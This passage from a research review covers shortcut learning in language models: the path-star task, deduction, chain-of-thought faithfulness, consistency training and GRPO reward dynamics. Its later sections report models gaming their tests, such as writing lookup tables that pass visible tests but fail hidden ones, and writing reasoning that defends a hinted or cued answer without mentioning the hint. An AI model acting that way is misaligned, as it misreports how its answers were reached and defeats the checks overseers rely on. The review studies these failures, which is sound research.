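DeepSeek-V3 did better than Qwen2.5-72B on all five kinds of change, but this is poor evidence that mixtures of experts are more robust. DeepSeek-V3 also has more than nine times as many parameters (671 billion in total) and comes from a different developer with different training data. DistractionIF includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but it also varies reasoning. Within the dense Qwen2.5 family, robustness mostly rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for style, source and sentence order.

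DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a closer match, since DeepSeek built both on the same base network. R1, the reasoning model, scored 6 to 12 points lower than V3. Reasoning training may have made it more sensitive to the form of a document, but random variation between attempts also lowers the score.

Fine-tuning made the largest difference. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 30,000 examples that paired the same correct answer with both the original and altered documents. The model's robustness to style changes rose from 10.0% to 96.5% with no change in architecture or size. The starting score was unusually low because they chose the SIG_Wiki cases from those on which this model and Mistral-7B lacked robustness.

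On a second test set, with different questions and web documents, the untrained model scored 87.5% for style, and fine-tuning raised this only to 88.5%. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer the right answer over a wrong one, raised it to 94.5%. The training objective therefore affected how well the improvement carried over to new documents, though fine-tuning did slightly better for format and metadata.

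### A shortcut created by the objective

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that shows how the training objective can create a shortcut. The model must find a path through a star-shaped graph, where several separate arms extend from one start node. Suppose node 7 is the start and the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→1→6. The prompt lists the six links in random order, followed by the start and a goal, such as 6. The right answer is then 7, 8, 1, 6. This path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 1 leads to 6, only 8 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 8.

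Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the prompt and the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Given 7 and 8, it can predict 1 just by finding the link that begins with 8, and it can then predict 6 by finding the link that begins with 1. It needs the goal only for the first step, where it must choose between 3 and 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying from the next link the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

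Unlike the word-overlap rule, the copying rule gives the right result for every token it covers. But once a model uses the rule, it no longer learns from those tokens how to trace the path back from the goal. It can learn that only from the first choice, and getting this choice right depends on every step of the backward search. If the search has l steps and the model must find the right operation among c possibilities at each one, there are cˡ combinations. Ten possibilities and five steps give 100,000 combinations, and one with a single wrong step predicts no better than one with five. The argument has exceptions, including short paths and models already inclined to repeat the same operation at every step.

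The researchers tested two transformers, a small one called GPT-Mini and the pretrained GPT-2 Large. They also tested Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. In the results below, every arm has five nodes, counting the start.

| Model | Standard, 2 arms | Standard, 5 arms | Placeholders, 2 arms | Placeholders, 5 arms | Reversed, 2 arms | Reversed, 5 arms |
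|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 49.8% | 19.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 48.9% | 19.4% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Mamba | 48.5% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 99.1% |

Under standard training, all three models did no better than picking an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models continued from that step to the end of the arm at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

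The other columns show results for changed training objectives. In placeholder training, a meaningless token replaced the earlier answer tokens, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. In reversed training, the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start. It could still copy, but it no longer faced the difficult first choice, because only one link leads into each node.

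The three models differed in size and pretraining, so their results can't be used to rank the architectures. All three failed in the same way under standard training, so neither GPT-2 Large's size nor Mamba's different design was enough to avoid the problem. When placeholders made copying impossible, only GPT-2 Large solved the five-arm graphs, which suggests that size or pretraining helped. But it still scored 0% with placeholders on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes.

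In another test, GPT-2 Large trained on the first choice alone and still scored at chance, so that choice was hard to learn even without the copying rule. The model needed the rest of the path to learn it.

### What changed supervision recovers

Frydenlund challenged the broader conclusion about next-token prediction in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), finding that models could learn the task with teacher forcing in altered settings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) tested a range of changes on small transformers with eight or nine layers. The models trained on up to 100 million newly generated graphs, usually with five random starts per setting. With links in random order and ordinary training, none learned the task.

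Randomly hiding some of the earlier answer tokens let all five runs learn graphs with three arms of five nodes, but none learned graphs with four arms of nine nodes. Another method trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes on the path from nearest to farthest. With this method, every run learned graphs with three arms of 12 nodes, but none fully learned those with five arms of 12 nodes.

Other changes left the copying rule fully available. Frydenlund varied the lengths of the arms, or asked for the arm containing any chosen node rather than always choosing the last node. Models could then learn the task on small graphs, so copying alone does not make it impossible. In both cases, some training questions had a goal only one or two links from the start, which let the model learn the backward search in stages.

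Frydenlund concludes that the standard task fails because it doesn't break the search into smaller problems, and that it is unnecessary to prevent the model from using the copying rule. This modifies the original explanation more than it contradicts it. The later nodes on a path could provide these smaller problems, but a model that predicts them by copying doesn't learn from them how to search backwards.

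Part of the difficulty comes from the architecture, because the transformers in these tests let each token use information only from earlier tokens. When the links are in random order, a model must therefore combine two links differently depending on which comes first. When Frydenlund listed each arm's links in order from the start outwards, still mixed with links from other arms, ordinary training succeeded in every run with up to four arms of five nodes.

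Only some kinds of intermediate steps helped. Models that wrote the target arm backwards before answering solved the task because they could copy one link at a time in the useful direction. When the intermediate steps paired the first and last node of every arm, only four of 80 runs learned the task. A model could name an arm's first node correctly and still fail to find its last node, even though following the arm required no choice between paths.

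In an undated *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan agrees that the complete failure depends on arms that don't branch, and that language differs in this respect. He also expects training on varied path lengths to solve the task, and accepts that chain of thought or reinforcement learning could help. He is still concerned that next-token training may waste useful information in the data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan had found some support for this in three-digit addition, where a model needed fewer examples when trained with placeholders than with standard training. The path-star task therefore shows clearly that a training objective can create a shortcut, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens when models train on ordinary text.

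### Deduction with and without written steps

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied a task in which the model gets a list of facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. For example, if A and B are facts and the rules are "A and B imply C" and "C implies D", then D follows in two steps. Surface features of the questions can also give away the answer. The model either answers directly, which the researchers call implicit reasoning, or writes out the derivation first.

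In randomly generated problems, the answer "provable" correlated with the number of rules (0.277) and with the number of times the queried statement appeared (0.431). A model could therefore do better than chance by counting. To prevent this, Vompa and Tammet made nearly identical problems with opposite answers. For instance, they might replace a rule needed for the proof with one that had the same conclusion but didn't complete the proof. In the combined data, the two correlations fell to 0.019 and 0.078.

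They also balanced the number of steps needed to settle provable and unprovable problems, because shallow problems were otherwise more likely to be unprovable. These measures do not remove every shortcut, since more complex features of the rules may still predict the answer.

The researchers trained eight-layer transformers with every combination of four changes and tested them on problems that were structured differently from the training problems and included irrelevant rules. One change was two-way attention, which let the model use information from the whole problem when processing each part. Another was training the model on both the direct answer and the derivation, without letting it use either one to produce the other. The table gives the average change in accuracy on proofs of up to six steps, the longest in the training data.

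| Change | Direct answers | Answers after written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on derivations as well as direct answers | +18.9 ± 8.4 points | −0.8 ± 6.3 points |
| Two-way attention within the problem | +8.4 ± 7.1 points | +6.0 ± 4.9 points |
| Reduced label correlations, with training on derivations | +7.1 ± 3.0 points | +3.7 ± 4.3 points (all models) |
| Reduced label correlations, without training on derivations | −0.6 ± 7.8 points | |
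| Extra feed-forward capacity | −2.4 ± 5.7 points | −0.8 ± 6.2 points |

Two-way attention is the cleanest test of architecture here, because it changes which tokens can exchange information without adding parameters. It improved direct answers, but training on derivations improved them more than twice as much. Reducing the label correlations did not clearly improve direct answers on these proofs unless the models also trained on derivations. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing useful to learn from when they disappear. Some of these gains may come from better deduction in general, because the test did not add or remove a cue while keeping the rest of a problem the same.

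They also tested a Universal Transformer, which passes the text through the same layer eight times. With the feed-forward component, it beat the ordinary model by 6.8 ± 3.5 points on the differently structured problems. Without that component, the difference was 0.8 ± 3.6 points. At the same width, one reused layer has about an eighth as many parameters as eight separate layers, so the two models are more clearly matched in number of passes than in size. The problems contained irrelevant rules, but the comparison did not measure how much those rules lowered each model's accuracy.

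Increasing the number of layers from eight to 128 made direct answers nearly as accurate as written derivations on proofs that needed at most six steps. Deeper models are also larger, so this is partly an effect of scale, but not entirely, because the models had trained on derivations and used two-way attention.

Written derivations remained more accurate than direct answers on longer proofs. A model that answers directly has to finish the deduction within a fixed number of layers, while a model that writes out a derivation gets another pass through the whole network with each token.

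## Prompted reasoning and training on written explanations

Writing out intermediate steps can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut while it is answering. Suppose a question says that a shop opened 9 years ago, sold 12 apples in the morning and sold twice as many in the afternoon, then asks for the total sold. A model that writes "24 in the afternoon" and then "12 + 24 = 36" gets its answer from two numbers that don't depend on the 9. A model that answers immediately has to get the total from the whole question, including the 9, in one step.

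Explanations can also help during training. If word overlap perfectly predicts the label in an entailment dataset, a model that only has to output the label can learn the overlap rule and nothing else. If the model also has to predict a reason, such as "the actor handed over the money, so the judge received it", word overlap helps little, and the model has to learn more about the meaning of the premise to lower its error.

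Neither benefit is certain, because a cue may determine the answer before the model writes anything, and the written reasoning then only justifies that answer. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), Turpin and colleagues gave models a prompt in which the answer to every multiple-choice example was (A). On a new question, the models wrote reasoning that defended (A) and did not mention the pattern.

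Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, set out what must hold for written steps to block a shortcut. In their analysis, a question X has a logical structure S, which determines the answer Y, and mentions events E, which don't affect the answer. The intended way to answer is

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(Y | s) P(s | X),

which means inferring the structure from the question and the answer from the structure. Written steps achieve this only if they capture S without being influenced by E, and if the model then bases its answer on the steps alone. Gui and Ji note that models often violate the latter condition, since they can still use the question directly when they write the answer.

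### Prompting a model to reason

Gui and Ji tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on PrOntoQA, a set of yes/no deduction problems. It scored 85.0% when the facts fitted common sense and 67.0% when swapped events made them implausible. When prompted to write a chain of thought, it scored 86.5% and 80.3%, so the gap fell from 18 points to about 6. Chain-of-thought prompting cut GPT-4o mini's gap from about 22 points to 13. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o's gap was only about 4 points smaller than GPT-4o mini's, though OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

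Gui and Ji found that adding worked examples to the chain-of-thought prompt partly undid the improvement, widening the gap again to 13 points for GPT-4o and about 16 for GPT-4o mini. On CLadder, a set of causal inference problems, there was almost no gap to begin with, but chain of thought still raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points. Higher accuracy with chain of thought therefore doesn't by itself show that a model relies less on shortcuts.

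Chua and colleagues found that many cues still influenced GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, when it reasoned before answering. It chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it, and 52 points more often when a black square marked it, as black squares had marked the right answers in earlier examples. They read 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue, and for most kinds of cue, none of the responses mentioned it.

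The reasoning could also look sound. One question asked what would produce stronger economic growth, and the cue pointed to a falling stock of capital goods. GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock could mean firms were investing in newer, more efficient technology. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, 27.2% of its responses contained biased reasoning that was internally consistent and supported the wrong answer.

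These results show that cues can still influence answers when models reason in writing, but not whether the reasoning weakened that influence. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares answers with and without a chain of thought when the prompt contains a user's or an authority's opinion. In most cases, chain of thought reduced sycophancy, the tendency to go along with such opinions. But on some questions, models went along with the opinion only when they reasoned first.

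A cue can also influence the answer by changing the reasoning steps. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests models that reason about images while a user pushes a wrong answer. On a reasoning-heavy task, giving a model the reasoning it had written without pressure corrected most of its sycophantic answers. The model was therefore using its reasoning, but the pressure had distorted it. Reasoning length had no consistent relationship with sycophancy.

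### Training on explanations with a planted cue

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested whether explanations help when a spurious cue perfectly predicts the label in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of 1,000 examples selected to contain such a cue. In one set, every offensive social media post had a present-tense verb and no inoffensive post did. The other main cues were the length of the text, a plural first noun, and membership of a group of texts with similar numerical representations.

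The researchers trained one version of the model on labels alone and another on human-written explanations followed by labels. They tested both on 500 ordinary examples, in which the cue did not reliably predict the label, and compared each version's accuracy with that of a model trained the same way on ordinary data. This comparison differs slightly from the reliance gap because it changes the training data instead of the test question. The table gives the results for davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four cues.

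| Task | Accuracy lost, labels only | Accuracy lost, with explanations | Final accuracy, labels only | Final accuracy, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible sentence (ComVE) | 5.1 points | 3.9 points | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Checking factual claims (CREAK) | 15.1 points | 6.0 points | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 20.3 points | 4.9 points | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Detecting offensive posts (SBIC) | 11.2 points | 4.7 points | 67.9% | 70.4% |

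Explanations reduced the loss by 1.2, 9.1, 15.4 and 6.5 points. The gain in final accuracy was smaller on three of the tasks, because davinci was slightly less accurate with explanations when there was no planted cue. Explanations also failed against one very simple cue, an @ sign in every offensive training post. Davinci's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the @ sign after training on labels only and 0.92 after training with explanations, and its accuracy was about 40% either way.

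The content of the explanations accounted for only part of the benefit. On CREAK and e-SNLI, real explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.3 points. Explanations taken from other examples with the same label, and so irrelevant to the text, raised it by 2.9 points. Ludan and colleagues suggest that having to write anything extra may distract the model from the cue, but they did not test this.

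They also ran the experiment on four sizes of GPT-3, so the effect of explanations can be compared with the effect of scale. The averages below are calculated from the separate results for each task and cue. The last two columns show how strongly the model's predictions correlated with the planted cue, so lower is better.

| Model | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Cue, labels only | Cue, explanations | Correlation with cue, labels only | Correlation with cue, explanations |
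|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (2.7B) | 79.7% | 66.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Babbage (6.7B) | 83.2% | 76.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Curie (13B) | 86.4% | 81.3% | 64.6% | 73.1% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Davinci (175B) | 88.0% | 86.2% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

At every size, adding explanations weakened the correlation with the cue more than moving up to the next model did. Explanations lowered it from 0.56 to 0.33 for Curie, while Davinci, which is 13 times as large, reached 0.39 without them. But Davinci without explanations was slightly more accurate than Curie with them (75.2% against 73.1%). In the two steps between smaller models, the larger model without explanations was also more accurate, but only by about one point. Moving from Ada to Davinci weakened the correlation far more than adding explanations to Ada did.

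Explanations therefore reduced reliance on the cue more than a single step up in model size did, but they also lowered general accuracy enough to cancel the advantage. Accuracy fell most for the small models, perhaps because they wrote poor explanations. The models learned from only 1,000 short human explanations, so the result may not apply to modern reasoning training.

### Why another study found harm

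Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on entailment and commonsense questions, with and without human explanations. For entailment, they used 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The datasets already contained spurious cues, so they did not plant any. Their tests included HANS and a "hard" subset of ordinary test questions on which the natural cues pointed to the wrong answer.

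Explanations often helped when there was little training data. On the hard entailment questions, GPT-2 Medium gained 3.6 points with 1,000 training examples but lost 1.4 points with 50,000. BART-base gained 1.4 points with 1,000 examples but lost 4.5 with 10,000. T5-base never clearly gained on these questions, while BART-large gained with little data and was not clearly harmed with more. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less.

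Differences in how strongly the cue predicts the label probably explain much of the disagreement. In natural data, more examples mean more exceptions to the cue. As with HANS, a model can learn from these exceptions without explanations, which may only add something else to learn. If the cue predicts the label perfectly, extra labeled examples reinforce it, and only explanations can direct the model to other features.

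Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue in the entailment data. With 1,000 examples and a correlation of 0.2 between cue and label, davinci scored 91.4% without explanations and 86.8% with them. With a perfect correlation, it scored 61.4% without explanations and 79.8% with them. Increasing the data to 4,000 examples at that correlation lowered the score without explanations to 58.8% and raised the score with them to 87.6%. They changed some training settings for the larger runs, so the effect of data size is less certain than the effect of cue strength.

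The studies also differed in whether the explanation came before or after the label. In the experiments by Ludan and colleagues, the model wrote its explanation first and could use it to choose the label. Ross and colleagues trained their models to give the label first, so the explanation could not affect the answer at test time and could help only by changing what the model learned. Neither study tested the order by itself, so its effect is unknown.

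Model size and the choice of measure account for some of the remaining difference. Ludan and colleagues also tested T5-base, one of the small models that Ross and colleagues used. On entailment, a planted cue lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points without explanations and by 10.5 points with them. But explanations also lowered its final accuracy from 68.2% to 45.2%, so the smaller loss mostly reflects a lower starting accuracy.

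Poor explanations may also teach shortcuts. Ross and colleagues found that BART-large did worse on most of their tests when trained with shuffled explanations than with labels alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar risk when small models learn from a larger model's reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't support the answer, the small model can learn to connect the question directly to the answer. The paper proposes giving more weight to examples whose reasoning supports the answer well. This risk is specific to imitation, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not require a model to copy reasoning from another source.

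### Training a model to ignore a cue

Chua and colleagues propose bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). They first have the model reason about a question without a misleading cue. They then add a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, and fine-tune the model to respond with its original reasoning. Because the cue points to a random option, which is sometimes the right one, the model learns that the suggestion carries no information rather than learning to avoid it.

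They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one kind of cue, a suggested answer, and tested it on different tasks and eight other kinds of bias. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on its own responses to unaltered questions. The table shows the rate of biased reasoning, which for most rows is how much more often the model chose the wrong answer because of the cue. In the row for option order, it is how often swapping the options changed the model's choice.

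| Bias | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Black squares mark right answers in examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Bet outcomes match the right answers in examples | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
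| Average of the eight other biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced biased reasoning by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the others. The control also reduced it, by 28% and 12% respectively, so part of the effect came from further fine-tuning of any kind. Accuracy without a cue barely changed, from 62.9% to 61.5%. On difficult MMLU questions, the share of responses with coherent biased reasoning fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

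Most of the improvement did not require training on written reasoning. When Chua and colleagues used only short answers in BCT and then tested the model with chain-of-thought prompts, biased reasoning on the other biases still fell by 30%. Pairing questions with and without a cue seems to have mattered more than the written reasoning.

General reasoning training usually has no such pairing, and on ordinary questions a cue and sound reasoning often lead to the same answer. Reasoning training can still weaken a shortcut if the shortcut leads to wrong answers on the training questions. BCT doesn't need correct answers, but someone has to specify the cue and write a version of the question without it. This is impossible for some biases. Multiple-choice options, for example, always appear in some order, so there is no neutral version.

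BCT also didn't make GPT-3.5's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the questions, and it lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) makes a related objection in its title. A user's suggestion is sometimes right, and a model trained to treat suggestions as noise has not learned to tell good ones from bad ones.

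### Changing the question or the updates

Gui and Ji's method, causality-aware post-training, removes cues from the question. GPT-4o mini replaces each event with a random capital letter, so "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1", and a smaller model then learns from the rewritten problems. Gui and Ji compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B on either answers alone or reasoning followed by answers. The table shows the results on PrOntoQA after training on 90% of the data, all of it consistent with common sense.

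| Training | Common-sense problems | Implausible problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100% | 58.0% | 42.0 points |
| Reasoning and answers | 100% | 74.0% | 26.0 points |
| Letters, answers only | 99.25% | 91.5% | 7.75 points |
| Letters, reasoning and answers | 99.5% | 93.0% | 6.5 points |

This comparison is close to the strict control needed for a fair test of reasoning, because the model saw the same questions with and without written steps. The steps cut the gap by 16 points, while replacing the events with letters cut it by about 34. With the cue removed this way, the steps made little further difference. With only 100 training examples, the steps cut the gap from about 38 points to 29, and letters alone cut it to about 5.

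However, GPT-4o mini also replaces the events with letters in the test questions, so the 3-billion-parameter model never sees the events, and the method does not show that it learned to ignore misleading ones. On CLadder, where the events misled models much less, using letters brought no clear benefit after training on most of the data. Reasoning with the original wording scored 95.4% on the common-sense problems, and reasoning with letters scored 93.1%.

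In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) change what the model learns from each question without changing the questions themselves. In one of their three artificial tasks, the model must decide whether a + b is at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label follows the shortcut "a is at least 5". For a = 7 and b = 1, the shortcut gives "yes", although the sum is 8.

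Shortcut-aware reasoning training examines the gradient of each training example, which is the direction in which the example would change the model's parameters. It gives less weight to an example if its gradient does not match the changes that would improve results on a separate validation set, or if the gradient comes mostly from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. It also removes parts of these gradients before updating the model.

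On test questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 19.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 87.9%. Reweighting alone reached 40.1%, and altering the gradients alone 40.5%. These are large gains, but the model had only 3.2 million parameters and each task had only two possible answers. What appear to be the same settings reached only 74.2% during the search for the best settings.

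The validation set also gives the method a major advantage, because all 500 of its examples follow the true rule, while most of the 2,000 training examples follow the shortcut. None of the 11 methods Cao and colleagues compared it with simply added the validation examples to the training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the treatment of gradients and how much from having examples that show the true rule.

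## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks only the final answer, so training should make shortcuts that produce wrong answers less common, even if nobody has noticed them. This is the main reason to expect RLVR to reduce reliance on spurious correlations.

### One GRPO update

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO while training its DeepSeekMath model. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), each response sampled for a question earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its score relative to the rest of the group is called its advantage:

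advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

For example, the model samples eight responses to the earlier question about apple sales at a shop that opened 9 years ago. Two give the right answer, 36, and six add the 9 and give 45. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

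The update makes the tokens of the two right responses more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

The model learns to ignore the 9 only because responses that ignore it score higher than others in the same group. The check itself doesn't identify the 9 as the problem. If all eight responses add the 9, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens about 66% of the time for a model that ignores the 9 in only 5% of its responses, since 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

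When only one response in a group is right, its advantage is +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. GRPO can therefore learn a lot from a rare right response, but only if the model samples one.

### When the reward penalizes a cue

A reward for correct answers can penalize reliance on a cue only on questions where following the cue gives a wrong answer. If word overlap, a familiar phrase or a user's hint always leads to the right answer in training, responses that rely on it receive full reward.

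A few exceptions may not be enough either. Suppose a question comes with a hint, and four of the eight responses copy it while the other four work out the answer. When the model works out the answer itself, it is right half the time.

| Responses | Advantage if the hint is right | Advantage if the hint is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four that copy the hint | +0.58 each | −0.58 each |
| Two that work out the right answer | +0.58 each | +1.73 each |
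| Two that work out a wrong answer | −1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Average of the four that work it out | −0.58 | +0.58 |

If the hint is right on 75% of questions, copying it has an average advantage of 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 0.58 = +0.29, so training reinforces copying even though it gives the wrong answer on a quarter of questions. The model's own working is right half the time in this example, so training stops reinforcing copying when the hint is right on half the questions or fewer. The number of exceptions needed to discourage reliance on a cue therefore depends on how well the model can do without it.

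In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used GRPO to train Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on arithmetic problems with hints. Each hint read "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number that was right 75% of the time. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often, and its overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score it would get by copying every hint. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned the hint.

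The outcome also depended on which tokens contributed directly to the updates of the model's parameters. In a variant where Jia and colleagues let only the chain-of-thought tokens do so, the model was substantially more accurate when the hint was wrong, although the reward rule was the same.

In a second experiment, models were asked to repair faulty programs and rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. They could also pass by writing a lookup table that listed the expected output for each test, and this shortcut never failed in training. Gemma3-4B soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a hidden set, while the share of its solutions that were lookup tables rose. Gemma3-12B learned the same shortcut, so tripling the model's size did not prevent it.

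### Testing what moves the final answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, make the broadest case that RLVR reduces spurious correlations. They divide a response into parts and test which of them affect the final answer. An ordinary model writes its steps and then an answer, and a reasoning model does the same after a long thinking stage.

The researchers replaced the written steps with random reasoning in one test and did the same to the thinking stage in another. In a third, they added "I think the answer is w" to the question, where w was a wrong answer. Each time, they held the other parts fixed and measured the change in accuracy.

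The average treatment effect is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it. Fu and colleagues divide its size by the largest possible effect to get the relative treatment effect. In their results, the largest possible effect is losing all the original accuracy, so the relative treatment effect equals the relative gap, (A − D) / A. If accuracy rises, they count the effect as zero.

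They use McNemar's test to decide whether an effect is real. It compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, to check whether chance could easily explain the imbalance. They count an effect as real if p is below 0.01. They then use the results to assign each model on each task to one of four causal structures.

| Structure | Do the written steps affect the answer? | Does a wrong suggestion affect it? | What Fu and colleagues infer |
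|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons to its answer (ideal) |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The steps justify an answer the model already favored |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | The model partly reasons and partly justifies |
| Isolation | No | No | The model has memorized the answer |

For a reasoning model, an effect of either the thinking stage or the steps counts as a "yes" in the first of these tests.

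DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 99.0% of three-digit multiplications right. With random steps it got 65.2%, a significant relative effect of (99.0 − 65.2) / 99.0 = 34.1%. It got 98.8% with random thinking and 98.2% with a wrong suggestion, and neither effect (0.2% and 0.8%) was significant. R1 therefore has the ideal structure on this task, because the steps affected its answer and the suggestion did not.

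Only the suggestion test measures reliance on a misleading cue. The steps test measures whether a model's answer depends on the steps it wrote, which is a different property and can conflict with robustness. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 93.2% when its steps were random. Fu and colleagues classify this as isolation and interpret it as memorization, but GPT-4 may have ignored the random steps and solved the problems again.

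The suggestion test is also narrow, because the researchers keep the written steps fixed while adding the suggestion. It can detect a model that writes sound steps and then gives the suggested answer anyway, but not a suggestion that would have distorted the steps themselves. Chua and colleagues found such distortion to be common in GPT-3.5's reasoning.

### Reasoning training and size in the same table

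Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six maths and logic tasks each. The ordinary models had the ideal structure in 30% of cases and the reasoning models in 63%. The last column below shows the number of tasks on which a wrong suggestion had a significant effect, based on the structures they report.

| Model | Main training method | Tasks with the ideal structure | Tasks affected by a wrong suggestion |
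|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Human preferences | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | Human preferences | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| ChatGPT | Human preferences | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4 | Human preferences | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
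| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Distillation and RLVR | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B | Almost entirely RLVR | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Wrong suggestions affected the ordinary models in 13 of 30 cases (43%) and the reasoning models in 10 of 30 (33%). This 10-point gap is much smaller than the reasoning models' 33-point advantage in ideal structures, which comes mostly from their closer dependence on their own steps.

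The groups aren't well matched either. The ordinary models include Llama-2 and ChatGPT, which are much older than the reasoning models, and four of the five were tested on GSM8K, while every reasoning model was tested on the harder Math500. The best comparison is among the three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned and distilled models each had three ideal structures, and QwQ-32B had five. Wrong suggestions affected the first two on three tasks each and QwQ-32B on none.

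Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters in Llama-2 added two ideal structures, as many as going from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to QwQ-32B. It also cut the number of tasks affected by a suggestion from five to none. But the 70B model's structure was isolation on four tasks, and Llama-2 7B had more room to improve than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Among the distilled models, both counts were the same at 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

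These counts are rough because they depend on whether an effect passes a significance threshold. On nine-digit addition, a wrong suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99.6% to 97.8%. This relative effect of 1.8% was significant, so R1 was not counted as having the ideal structure. A smaller Qwen model was counted as having it on the logic test FOLIO, because an effect of 3.8% there was not significant. FOLIO had only 204 questions, compared with 500 on the addition test, so small effects were harder to detect on FOLIO.

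Low accuracy can hide a large effect. On multiplication, random steps and a wrong suggestion each reduced the accuracy of Mistral-7B-DPO, a model trained on preferences, by 60% in relative terms. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the model was classified under isolation, as if nothing had influenced it. The same problem might explain some of Llama-2 70B's apparent resistance.

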